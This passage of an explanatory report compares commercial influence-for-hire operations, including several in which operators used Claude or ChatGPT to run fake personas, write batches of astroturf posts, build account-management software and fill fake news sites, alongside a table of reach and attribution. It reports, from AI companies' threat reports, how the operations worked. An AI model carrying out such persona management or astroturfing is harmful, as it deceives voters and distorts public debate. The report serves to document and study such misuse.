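Voter profiling for political clients is older still. The Oxford Internet Institute (2021) found that Ecuador's government spent $5.2 million in 2012 and 2013 on a contract with the company Illuminati Lab to develop a centre for "profiling and manipulation techniques". The company also had a major role in the country's 2013 election. Gizmodo reported the institute's finding that private companies ran manipulation campaigns in at least 48 countries in 2020, nearly twice as many as the year before. Campaigns in 30 countries used data to target political advertisements at particular users, according to the University of Oxford (2021).

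Cheap writing was the main thing these firms lacked. In 2019 the Egyptian marketing firm New Waves paid recruits $180 a month to praise Sudan's military from fake accounts. In 2022 a Russian operation called Cyber Front Z reportedly employed several hundred people at about $440 a month each, with a quota of 200 posts a day. A language model can draft 200 short posts in minutes, which removes much of the wage bill, but it doesn't supply the accounts or an audience.

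### Operations that used AI

Anthropic described its first influence-as-a-service case in April 2025. An unnamed operator used Claude to run about 100 personas on X and Facebook for clients with different political aims. Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided when each should comment, like or share. In the Malaysian case, by contrast, Anthropic mainly describes Claude building the software that managed the accounts.

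The French agency LKM Company, described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, concentrated on websites. Its fake news sites published in about 20 languages and were aimed mainly at the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The agency instructed Claude to include three or four links to other pages on the same site in every article, to raise the site's position in search results. Anthropic does not mention any similar attempt to attract readers to Malaysia Pulse.

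The Kenyan case was much simpler. One person gave Claude a topic, talking points and hashtags, and received batches of 50 posts written to look like spontaneous public opinion. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was breaking apart before the 2027 election. The person also used the same template to advertise shops, with a link in every fifth post. Four batches, or 200 posts, would have met the daily quota of one Cyber Front Z employee.

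The operation that Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates is the closest to the Malaysian platform in its range of work. The operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and created a front organisation that copied a real human rights group. It also compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament, on journalists, and on United Nations investigators who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan. The operator had Claude write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic's summary of trends refers to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but its account of the case says it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience.

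OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has also found commercial operators. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts whose users were probably staff at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. They posed as Americans and posted comments and cartoons that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins across several social networks. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has an interest in how the public sees criticism of them, but it acknowledged that the operators were exploiting existing concerns.

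The table compares these operations with the Malaysian platform. "Reach" is the company's own rating on the Breakout Scale, where a higher category means wider spread.

| Case | Seller or operator | Target | Assets | What the AI did | Reach | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian platform (2026) | BBS Bilisim, according to Anthropic | Malaysian voters | About 1,000 X accounts, a news site, dossiers and voter profiles | Built software, rewrote news, revised dossiers | Category Two | Malaysiakini reports the company's denial; client unknown |
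| Multi-client network (2025) | Unnamed commercial operator | Audiences in several countries | About 100 personas | Wrote comments and chose when personas would act | No category; nothing went viral | Anthropic named no firm or client |
| French agency (2026) | LKM Company | Audiences on six continents | About 70 news sites, 70 matching X accounts, more than 250 commenting accounts | Wrote and rewrote articles | Category Two | Anthropic names the agency; clients unconfirmed |
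| Kenyan operation (2026) | One person who also advertised shops | Kenyan public | Fake accounts and local influencers; no number given | Turned talking points into posts | Category One | Operator's identity unknown; possible alignment with the ruling coalition |
| UAE-linked operation (2026) | One operator working for officials | The Muslim Brotherhood and critics of the UAE | About 300 accounts, a front organisation, files on individuals | Wrote reports, testimony and profiles | Category Three | Anthropic links it to UAE officials with high confidence |
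| Data-centre campaign (2026) | Probably a private Chinese technology company | US public and Chinese dissidents | X accounts; no number given | Wrote comments, made images, helped with code | Category One | OpenAI infers provincial government clients but names none |

### What is ordinary about the Malaysian case

The operation used a thousand fake accounts, many more than the other AI cases but far fewer than Team Jorge. Like the network that Meta removed in 2022 and the Kenyan posts, the accounts were meant to inflate support for a sitting government. So were the comments on Anwar's Facebook page, if Malaysiakini is right.

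Filling a website with other people's work is common as well. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a fake research institute that Russian users of ChatGPT were promoting. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's site and found that 34 were copies, some under the wrong author's name. The copied scholarship made the institute look respectable, and the institute's own "sovereignty index" favoured Russia.

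None of the operations in the table is known to have reached a mass audience, although AI companies often catch such operations early. Access to a strong language model has evidently not been enough to attract readers.

The clients of influence-for-hire operations also often remain unknown. When a client is identified, the evidence usually comes from documents or people's accounts. In the Philippines, a senator told a hearing that the Chinese embassy had hired a public relations firm in Manila, and PCIJ's *Rewriting reality* (2025) reports that the news site Rappler used internal documents to uncover a network of fake accounts posing as working-class Filipinos.

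### What is unusual about it

The Malaysian platform stands out for combining voter data, fake accounts, a fake news site and dossiers in one commercial product. LKM Company also had fake accounts and news sites, but Anthropic reports no voter profiling or dossiers there. The Kenyan operator had only posts. The UAE-linked operation had accounts, dossiers and a front organisation, but profiled selected politicians and journalists rather than an electorate.

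Two other cases in Anthropic's report also combined profiling with fake accounts. A group aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition movement collected data from more than 500 social media channels to profile people inside Iran, and it also ran coordinated Instagram accounts. Anthropic linked the other case, a commercial surveillance system, to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The system sorted social media users in Iran and the Gulf into six groups, such as urban, clerical and military, and its builder was preparing more than 255 fake accounts. The Malaysian platform is more directly useful to a party or candidate because, unlike the other two, it included election data for every seat in a national parliament.

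The approach to MCMC, which regulates online content in Malaysia, is also unusual. Investigators in the other cases in the table did not report that a seller of fake accounts had sought work from such a regulator. Meta linked the 2022 network to an arm of the state, which raised a different concern. A foreign seller is also new among the best-known Malaysian cases, which involved domestic parties, officials or supporters, although someone may well have bought the earlier automated accounts abroad.

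The combination of voter profiles, fake accounts and dossiers may look newer than it is, because Anthropic can see work that social networks cannot. An older firm might have sold all three together while Facebook saw only the accounts.

Anthropic does not connect the voter profiles with the fake accounts, so it is also unclear how closely the platform's parts worked together. The operators may have built a single integrated system or sold four fairly ordinary services under one name.
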